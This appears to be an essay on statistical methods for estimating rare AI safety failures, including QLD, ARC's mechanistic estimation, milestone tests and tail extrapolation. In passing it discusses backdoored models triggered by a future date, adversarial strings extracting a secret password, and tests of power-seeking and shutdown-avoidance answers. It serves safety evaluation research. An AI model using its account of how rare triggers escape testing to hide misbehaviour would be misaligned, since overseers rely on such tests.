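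Outside trials, a hidden factor may also influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues considered the suggestion that a hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain that without any effect of smoking, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could name such a trait.

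A tester can do the same with κ. Suppose the developer will release the model if it fails on grave, unpressed requests less than once in a million prompts. The estimate is one in ten million, so the model meets that threshold for any κ below 10, or below about 8 after allowing for chance variation in the counts. The tester then has to judge whether κ could plausibly be as high as 8.

Large values of κ are unfortunately plausible. The odd string of characters that appears in one prompt in a million gives a κ of 11. For two normally distributed scores cut at three standard deviations, a correlation of about 0.26 gives a κ of 10. Cornfield's argument was strong because the hidden trait had to be so powerful, but in the tester's case a rare, ordinary fault would be enough.

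### Measuring κ somewhere else

Physicists can address this by measuring κ in a validation region and using the result. ATLAS physicists did so in *Search for emerging jets in pp collisions* (2025). They found that the predicted and actual counts in a validation region differed by 3 per cent, and used that figure as the uncertainty from this source in the signal region.

The step is sound only if κ, or at least its distance from 1, is about the same in both regions. This requires that whatever makes the variables depend on each other operates in both regions and accounts for a similar share of the events in each. *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* says that the success of validation regions often depends on "how closely they mirror" the signal region.

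The CMS physicists who traced κ to mismeasured jets compared the simulated κ with real data in two control samples, one of events with two leptons and one of events with fewer jets than most of their signal regions required. They also increased the number of mismeasured events in the simulation, to confirm that κ would change in the same way in the sample with fewer jets as in the signal region. An error in the simulated number of such events should then have shown up in that control sample. They still assigned uncertainties of 13 to 39 per cent to κ, with the largest where the missing momentum was greatest.

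They could do this because they knew the common cause. The odd string of characters shows what can happen when the tester doesn't know it. In the closure test on middling requests, the string would add only three failures to the expected 30, so the model would almost certainly pass, with a measured κ of about 1.1. In cell A, the string adds failures at the same rate, but ordinary failures are a hundred times rarer, so the string causes ten times as many failures as everything else together, and κ is 11.

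κ can also grow without any hidden fault. Take the two normal scores with a correlation of 0.5, and move the threshold for failure:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Replies that fail on the first score | Share of those that also fail on the second | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 39% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 18% | 11 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6% | 51 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.5% | 500 |

The correlation is the same in every row. A tester who measured κ at two standard deviations and used it at three would get an estimate 4.6 times too low. Continuing the trend from the first two rows would give a κ of about 24, still only half the true value. (A fine grid of narrow cells would do better, because in a normal distribution κ is the same for every block of small, equal cells. Language-model failures may have no such regularity.)

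As the threshold rises, the second failure becomes less likely given the first (third column), but κ keeps rising because this probability falls much more slowly than it would under independence. For any normal pair with a correlation below 1, the probability eventually approaches zero. Statisticians call such variables asymptotically independent, but as *Multidimensional extremal dependence coefficients* (2017) warns, considerable dependence can remain before the limit is reached.

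For other pairs, called asymptotically dependent, the share levels off above zero. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) compares the two patterns and finds signs of asymptotic dependence in the stock returns of JP Morgan and Citibank. If each failure becomes ten times rarer, double failures become a hundred times rarer under independence but only ten times rarer under asymptotic dependence. For the normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, they become roughly twenty times rarer.

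A tester extrapolating from common failures to rare ones needs to know which of these patterns applies. Moderate thresholds are a poor guide, because two pairs of scores can look alike there and behave quite differently at extreme ones. Telling them apart requires counting double failures at the extreme, which the extrapolation was meant to avoid.

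## Experiments that multiply the probabilities of common partial events

Nobody can run a large chatbot often enough to count its rarest double failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead ran very small language models billions of times to test several ways of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. Their Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the method most similar to the ABCD estimate that anyone has tried on a language model.

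Wu and Hilton studied harmless single words instead of harmful replies. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. The models they studied always output the token with the highest score. For each of many target tokens, they asked how often a random input would make the model output that token.

### Recombining two parts of an activation

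Just before the scores, these models turn the input into a list of 512 numbers, called an activation. QLD uses the activations from n random inputs in five steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and so that perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
2. Find the smallest change from the average activation that would make the target token win. The direction of this change is the one that matters most for the target.
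3. Split each activation into a part a, which lies along that direction, and a part b, which contains everything else. Across the n samples, a and b are uncorrelated.
4. Treat a and b as independent, and combine every a with every b. This turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones.
5. Report the share of synthetic activations for which the target token wins.

If the target won exactly when a passed one threshold and b passed another, step 5 would apply the product rule for two partial failures, multiplying the share of samples that pass the first threshold by the share that pass the second. QLD is more flexible because it also counts cases where a very large a makes up for an unhelpful b.

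With 65,536 inputs (2¹⁶), the method produces about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the program sorts the a values once and counts how many fall inside each interval instead of checking every activation.

Recombining the parts helps only if both contribute to the rare output. In an idealised case where a and b matter equally, Wu and Hilton calculate that an output with probability p needs roughly 1/√p samples instead of 1/p. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, that means 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

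### How accurate the recombined samples were

Wu and Hilton used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including Python code, English words, Spanish text and strings of hexadecimal digits. To find each token's true rate, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. For each of the 24 combinations of model and input type, they then picked 256 target tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, though two combinations had fewer. They allowed each method only about 2¹⁶ runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never see a target token.

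As a precaution similar to blinding, they developed the methods on four kinds of input and finalised them before trying the other four, which gave similar results.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method missed the true rate, calculated from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
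| Fitting a normal distribution to the score gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Better of two importance sampling methods | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The first row represents ordinary sampling, which at this budget gives no information about which tokens are rarer. QLD did better than that but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that favour the target and then corrects for that bias. An error of a factor of nine is large when all the true rates lie within a factor of 10,000 of each other.

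QLD's performance also varied a lot between inputs. With the four-layer model, it reduced the typical error from a factor of 15 to a factor of 7 on Python code ending in a colon, but only from 16 to 14 on hexadecimal strings.

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because the other source of error, an uneven split between a and b, should disappear with enough samples. This is direct experimental evidence that more data from common events does not remove the error caused by a wrong assumption about how those events combine.

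Even these results somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, and a tester with a real model would not know any such rates. A later comparison on the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, omitted this adjustment. Importance sampling then often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, because it had found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

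The likely reason is that a and b are uncorrelated but not independent. Language-model activations contain occasional extreme values, and the rescaling in step 1 does not remove every link between them. QLD can then pair an extreme a with a b that never occurs with it in a real activation.

The same paper introduces an alternative to QLD that moves a population of activations towards the target in stages and multiplies the shares that survive each stage. This method was more accurate than QLD at all three model sizes when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally on a logarithmic scale. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A cautious tester might prefer QLD for that reason, but researchers have observed this tendency only in models with up to four layers.

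### Getting independence from a network's structure

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They kept working on methods like QLD despite its results because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, and sometimes nobody can. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might be unable to forge documents from 2032 well enough to convince it. But suppose three neurons in the model each check one clue, and the model misbehaves when all three fire. Someone who found this arrangement could estimate how often the model misbehaves without having an input that triggers it.

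In a similar example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas ARC says that about three million are enough to estimate the three separate rates.

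Three million inputs is optimistic, because a million per condition would produce one example of each on average, and the chance of seeing all three conditions at least once would be only about 25 per cent. To get a standard error of 17 per cent, the tester would need about 100 examples of each, and so 300 million inputs, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

The independence claim matters far more. Without it, the three rates show only that the catastrophe happens on at most one input in a million, which is the Fréchet bound. The further reduction by a factor of 10¹² comes entirely from the tester's belief that the events are independent. If a hidden common cause produced all three events on just one input in a billion, the true rate would be a billion times the estimate.

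ARC's answer is that independence should fail only for a reason, and that the reason should be visible in the network. A footnote gives an example with three random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One part of a circuit checks whether the first two bits are both 1, and another checks whether the last two are. Each check succeeds a quarter of the time, so the product rule predicts that both succeed one time in sixteen. The right answer is one in eight, because both checks use the middle bit, so κ, as defined earlier, is 2. This dependence can be found by inspecting the wiring, but not by measuring the two success rates.

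A later post by a researcher at ARC describes the aim as breaking a model into simple pieces that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a well-informed observer has no reason to expect a link between them. Under what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, if an estimate that treats the pieces as uncorrelated is wrong, some structure should explain the error. Researchers can then add that structure to the estimate.

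This is a better argument for independence than a low correlation in a sample, because it could also apply to events that no sample contains. But the approach is still a research programme, and it has produced few such justifications so far. The same researcher says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In theory, someone could also scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the finished network would reveal its structure. ARC therefore wants to record the structure as it forms during training.

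### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has organised this work around the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for every type of network, some method estimates average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure that is roughly no longer than the list of the network's weights. It must be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined this term, but it roughly means that the method never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones.

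For example, suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tried so far. A sampler would estimate an average output of 1. If the network's known structure suggests an average of 0, a mechanistic method treats those hundred inputs as exceptions and does not extrapolate from them to the rest, unless someone explains why the output is always 1.

In symbols, a method that gets as much computing time as N runs of the network must have a squared error no larger than Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. (To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires this accuracy only on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.)

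Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If a failure has probability 10⁻⁹, the variance is also about 10⁻⁹. With N = 100,000 samples, the permitted error is √(10⁻⁹/10⁵) = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the true rate, so an estimate of zero would pass. ARC hopes that a method able to match sampling on every network would do much better on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

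The best results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how the neurons' averages, variances and correlations change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. Versions that use more compute also track how three or more neurons vary together.

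In a wide random network, the typical covariance between two different neurons shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so the random choice of weights makes the neurons nearly independent. The method therefore doesn't assume independence, and it calculates corrections for the dependence that remains.

Wu and colleagues proved that, when high accuracy is required, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. Its advantage was greater for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples would take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller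 than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

ARC has also worked on estimating how often a random point lies on the correct side of many planes at once, a problem that is closer to the three conditions. ARC reports a method that competes with sampling when the planes are random, but lists the problem as unsolved when the planes come from a learning algorithm.

Training causes the same difficulty in whole networks, because it can create links among many neurons that a random network would almost never contain. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes attempts to analyse tiny trained networks, which had to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

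| Weights in the network | Accuracy on the task | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Predicted the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights |
| 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling |
| 432 | 95.3% | Did not match sampling |

ARC says that matching sampling on the network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough. Large language models have billions of weights. In 2026, ARC launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, but the contest uses random networks. For now, nobody can use this approach to justify multiplying the probabilities of two failures in a real chatbot.

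### Multiplying the steps of a task

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated how likely an AI agent was to complete dangerous tasks with many steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Complete successes were too rare to count, so they divided each task into milestones, estimated the chance of passing each one, and multiplied those probabilities.

Multiplying along a chain of steps does not in itself require independence. The rule

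P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

is always exact. To use it, though, testers need to know how well the agent does at step 3 after completing steps 1 and 2 by itself, which may almost never happen. Phuong and colleagues instead started the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. They had to assume that an agent does as well from a prepared state as from one it has reached by itself.

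Later that year, Højmark and colleagues ran a closure test of the method on tasks where they could also measure the success rate of complete runs. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, partly because an agent can sometimes finish a task while skipping the milestones. A second method from Phuong and colleagues, in which a human expert repeatedly picked the best of several attempts, underestimated the success rate on every task, and by more.

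An underestimate is the dangerous error here because it makes an agent look less capable of causing harm than it is. QLD mostly overestimated. Multiplying partial events therefore doesn't err in a consistent direction that a tester could rely on for safety.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives the assumptions needed for milestone tests to certify that a model is safe. Its example comes from Phuong and colleagues, who had two Gemini 1.0 models try to implement a research paper in four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

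Suppose the chance of passing, p, is the same at each milestone. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, forty failures put an upper limit of 0.088 on p, with 97.5 per cent confidence. If testers can multiply the four probabilities, the upper limit for passing all four milestones in a row is 0.088⁴, or about one in 17,000. If the successes could depend on each other in any way, the agent might pass all four milestones whenever it passed one, and the limit would remain 0.088. The same forty failures therefore give a limit nearly 1,500 times lower when testers can multiply.

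The result also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the developer wants the chance of completing the task to stay below 1 per cent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task within B attempts at individual milestones is at most (B − 3) × p⁴. This bound allows 169 attempts, and a computer search raised the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10 attempts, because it can retry each milestone separately until it passes. An agent that saves its work to files is probably closer to the second case.

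These figures require that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Bounding the average chance is not enough, because a hidden common cause could link the steps. If that cause makes both of two steps succeed in 1 per cent of deployments, and both fail in the rest, multiplying their average chances gives one in 10,000, but the agent completes both in 1 per cent of deployments. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that milestone tests do not check this assumption. Their result certifies the agent in the mathematical model, but it certifies a real agent only if the developer can defend the assumption in some other way.

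### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Software engineers have tested independence directly. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer. The vote would go wrong only when several programs failed at once, which would be very rare if their failures were independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on this idea in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

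The programs were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. Assuming independence therefore underestimated the number of shared failures by a factor of about ten, even though the students had worked separately.

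Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown the year before why this could happen without any copying or shared training. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input. If two programmers work independently, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

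The first term is the product rule's prediction, and the second is never negative. Programs written independently therefore fail together more often than the product rule predicts, unless every input is equally hard. If 1 per cent of inputs are hard and each program fails on a tenth of those and no others, the average failure rate is one in 1,000. The product rule predicts that both programs will fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

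(The variance could be offset if the programmers used methods that struggled with different inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that double failures could then be even rarer than under independence. Someone would have to arrange for this difference, however, and check that it had worked.)

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, because developers train them on much of the same text and often with similar methods. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33 per cent of the time.

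That figure describes what happens once both models have failed, not how often they fail together, so it does not measure κ. It does suggest that many of the errors have a shared cause. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 2025. As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike, according to a measure that accounts for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right. Language models used as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

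Both studies relied largely on questions with known answers, so they do not show how often two models would miss the same harmful reply. They do weaken the case for assuming that graders err independently, including the separate graders suggested earlier for the two properties of a reply. If two graders from different companies each miss 5 per cent of harmful replies, they would both miss the same reply 0.25 per cent of the time under independence, but the actual figure could be anywhere from zero to 5 per cent. A developer can measure it by giving both graders the same set of known harmful replies and counting those that both miss.

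## Experiments that extrapolate from frequent failures to rare ones

Multiplying the rates of partial failures works only if the tester knows how those failures depend on each other. Extrapolating along a single variable avoids that problem. The tester gives every query a risk score, measures how quickly scores become rarer as they rise, and extends the trend to the number of queries the model will receive once deployed. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this in 2025 on the company's Claude models.

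### A score for queries that have not failed yet

A test that produces no failures doesn't show which queries came closest to causing one. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single sampled reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If one query has a p of one in a billion and another has a p of one in a thousand, a tester who samples one reply to each will probably see no failures, even though the second query is a million times more likely to cause one.

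Estimating such small probabilities by sampling would be very expensive. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence per topic and calculated the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every token as it goes along, so one run gives the answer, however small it is. The drawback is that this leaves out all the other ways of wording a harmful reply. (Angell and colleagues have since found a cheaper way to estimate a query's chance of producing any harmful reply.)

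They then convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and one in two gives 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a line extended through the scores cannot predict a probability above 100 per cent.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem covers a wide range of distributions, and shows that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of only three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the chance that the maximum stays below x is

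exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

for some constants μ and β. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε for tiny ε. The chance S of exceeding x therefore satisfies

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

which is a straight line. Each equal step up in score makes queries rarer by the same factor.

The forecast uses only the ten highest scores in the test. Jones and colleagues treat the highest of m scores as a one-in-m event, the second highest as two-in-m, and so on, and fit the line log S = aψ + b through these ten points by least squares. The riskiest of n queries in use should then have a score of about

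ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

They expect the Gumbel pattern by analogy with training. A language model's error falls as a power law as it trains for longer, and searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. This analogy is suggestive but does not prove that the pattern holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the Gumbel pattern does not guarantee a straight tail over the range that matters. The maximum of samples from a normal distribution follows the pattern, but the logarithm of S for that distribution keeps bending downwards, roughly as −x²/2.

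### An invented forecast

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, the riskiest has one in 10,000, and the eight between them lie on a straight line. On this line, −log p shrinks by a third each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

| Riskiest query in | Power of ten | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% | measured |
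| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |

The tester can also use the same line to estimate how many queries should cause the failure more than half the time, which is about one in 2.4 billion, and how likely the model is to fail at least once. Over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent. The riskiest of those queries has only a 1.7 per cent chance of causing a failure, but the risks from many slightly less risky queries add up. Jones and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments.

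The forecast is sensitive to the few points used to make it. If the riskiest query had a probability about a third as large, and the tester drew the line through the first and tenth points, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 per cent.

### From 900 queries to 90,000

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts with a closure test, in which the right answers are known. They chose 19 topics concerning dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries on each. They then divided these queries into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for real use.

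Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, made from 900 test queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes tested, from 100 to 1,000 test queries and from 10,000 to 90,000 queries in use, the figure was 72 per cent.

The average error across all these settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. Since 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of a thousand on average. But some of the true probabilities were so small that many of these errors would make no practical difference.

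For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores (a log-normal fit, since the scores are logarithms). This fit had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line through the ten highest scores. The log-normal fit probably does worse because its shape depends on all the test queries, most of which are far less risky than the top ten. Physicists choose sidebands close to the signal region for a similar reason.

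One underestimate in every three forecasts is still a lot for a safety test. A developer who released a model whenever the forecast was acceptable would be relying on the forecasts most likely to be too low.

Two further experiments come closer to what a developer wants to know. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions, instead of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. The method's average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the riskiest query in use would be no worse than the riskiest in the test. When some query in use succeeded more than half the time but no test query did, the method predicted this three times out of four.

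In the other experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But when no instructions in the test had led the model to prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method's advantage was smaller.

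### The same queries in testing and in use

All these results depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries a model receives in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it was true in their experiments because they drew both sets from the same pool. But real users change their behaviour, and people who want to misuse a model adapt to its defences. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users but less with determined attackers.

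Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a very slight difference between the two distributions can ruin the forecast. Suppose two queries in every 100,000 come from a new and dangerous source. The usual measures of the difference between distributions would barely change, but the riskiest query in 100,000 would probably come from the new source, and its score could be arbitrarily high.

A tester can allow for a difference between testing and use by assuming a limit on it. If each high level of risk is at most ten times as common in use as in testing, the tester can forecast for ten times as many queries. In the example, this would raise the predicted risk for 100,000 queries from 1.7 to 6.5 per cent. The limit of ten has the same role as the limit K on the interaction factor. The tester has to justify it from knowledge of the users, because the test queries contain no evidence about it.

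### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out why the forecasts go wrong when the distributions are identical. They divided the error into rank, curvature and occupancy terms, plus a remainder.

The rank term exists even if the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its true rarity is typically closer to one in 1,800. The method therefore overestimates how common high scores are and tends to predict too much risk. Fitting the line to predict rarity from score, rather than score from rarity, raises the forecast further.

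Fitting a line through ten scores and extrapolating it a hundredfold gives an average forecast for 100,000 queries that would be about right for 460,000. This bias grows with the length of the extrapolation, which fits Jones and colleagues' observation that their overestimates grew in the same way.

This bias errs on the side of caution, but it is modest. On the example line, going from 100,000 to 460,000 queries raises the highest elicitation probability from 1.7 to 4.4 per cent, less than a threefold increase. Random error can easily exceed the bias. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, as in one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the random error on a perfectly straight tail is about three times the bias.

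The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. A straight line overestimates the risk if high scores become rare faster and faster, and underestimates it if they become rare more and more slowly.

The occupancy term is the dangerous one. It arises when a rare kind of query carries a high risk, and the queries in use include some of that kind but the test does not. If the kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance of this happening with m test queries and n in use is about

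e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε))

Suppose that in the example one query in 10,000 has an unusual wording that makes the model fail half the time. There is about a 90 per cent chance that this wording is absent from a test of 1,000 queries but appears in the next 100,000. The tester would then forecast about 0.1 failures in use, but the ten or so unusual queries would cause about five.

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison is better than they perhaps intended, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and nobody could predict it from measurements made above it. (A trigger that someone has deliberately planted in a model would be an extreme case.)

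Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored each prompt marked as toxic by the probability that the reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. Despite its cautious bias, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues may have been too low less often because one model wrote all the queries on each topic from one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than real prompts are.

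Schwarzer and Niekum note that a generalised Pareto distribution, which can follow tails that a straight line cannot, may reduce the curvature error, but fitting it would still provide no information about a kind of query missing from the test.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Instead of changing the forecast to suit the model, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to suit the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for use. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one and adjust the model to reduce the error. The quantity they minimise, called the forecastability loss, is

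Σ wⱼ × (forecast of the j-th highest score − actual j-th highest score)²

where the weights wⱼ make each tenfold increase in the number of queries count equally.

Training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of failing rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a query's score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

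Their language-model experiment is a password game. The model receives a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it, and each query tries to extract the word. About 0.3 per cent of the queries contain character strings optimised by a computer search to make the model reveal the word. A test of 44 queries usually has none of these, but the 891 queries in deployment usually include at least one. They trained the model on 33 passwords and evaluated the forecasts on seven others.

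In a second experiment, a small neural network steers an agent across a grid to a goal. Most grids are harmless, but about one in 650 is full of traps.

They also tried a gentler version of the training on a harder password game and on the toxic WildChat prompts. This version keeps the risk scores close to their original values. The table shows how much each kind of training reduced the squared error. The last column gives the square root, which is a better guide to how much closer the forecasts came.

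| Experiment | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | 60 times | 8 times |
| Grid with traps | 14 times | 4 times |
| Harder password game, gentler training | 4.4 times | 2 times |
| WildChat, gentler training | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

In the password game, training the model directly to keep the secret reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of less than six. It prevented leaks about as well as forecastability training, with both lowering the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. On the grid, direct training improved the forecasts by a factor of 15, slightly more than forecastability training did. After Schwarzer and Niekum corrected both sets of forecasts with a simple formula fitted to the training examples, forecastability training improved them by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for direct training.

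The first row of the table is of limited use to a developer, because nobody needs an accurate forecast of the worst leak if training has made it 40 orders of magnitude less likely. The gentler training is more relevant to measurement because it leaves the model nearly unchanged. It improved the forecasts for every held-out password and for 33 of 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts, though the gains were small. In one WildChat set, which Schwarzer and Niekum picked for its large initial error, the typical error fell from a factor of about 30 to about 4.

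Training against a risk score can also make the score unreliable. The password game only checks whether the reply begins with the password, so a model could learn to reveal it a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and checking only the first word would have missed 170 of them. The versions given forecastability training and direct training did not leak it in any of their replies.

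The training needs examples of the rare, dangerous kind of query, and this limitation is harder to overcome. Schwarzer and Niekum had them because they built the query sets themselves, and they tested the trained models only on new sets of the same kinds. A developer who has never seen a kind of dangerous query can't train the model to fail predictably on it.

### A sideband on one side only

Tail extrapolation is a sideband fit with all the measurements on one side. The sideband is the ten riskiest test queries, and the signal region is queries riskier than any in the test. The ABCD estimate assumes that two variables are independent, whereas tail extrapolation assumes that one variable has a smooth tail and that nothing new happens past the last measured point. Tail extrapolation is especially useful in practice because the tester doesn't need to see a single failure.

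The length of the extrapolation matters too. Jones and colleagues tested their method over at most three orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic plot, as they argue, forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation, but each further tenfold increase also brings in kinds of query that were too rare to appear before. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 would span more than six orders of magnitude. Starting from a million test queries, it would span between three and four, which is much closer to the range they tested.

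A tester can check whether the measured part of the tail is straight. On a straight tail, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores should on average equal twice the next gap, three times the gap after that, and so on. If these multiples grow or shrink steadily, the tail is curved. But ten scores provide only nine gaps, and each multiple typically varies by as much as its average, so the check would catch only a severe curve.

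A closure test is better. With 1,000 queries, the tester could fit the line to a random 100, use it to forecast how risky the riskiest of the other 900 is, and repeat this with many splits. Good forecasts would support using the line for failures as rare as about one query in a thousand. However, the splits all reuse the same 1,000 queries, so a kind of query missing from those 1,000 can't affect the result.

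Even a perfect forecast is not an upper bound. Suppose a tester knew the exact score that one query in n exceeds. The chance that at least one of n random queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63 per cent for large n, so the riskiest query in use would usually exceed the forecast.

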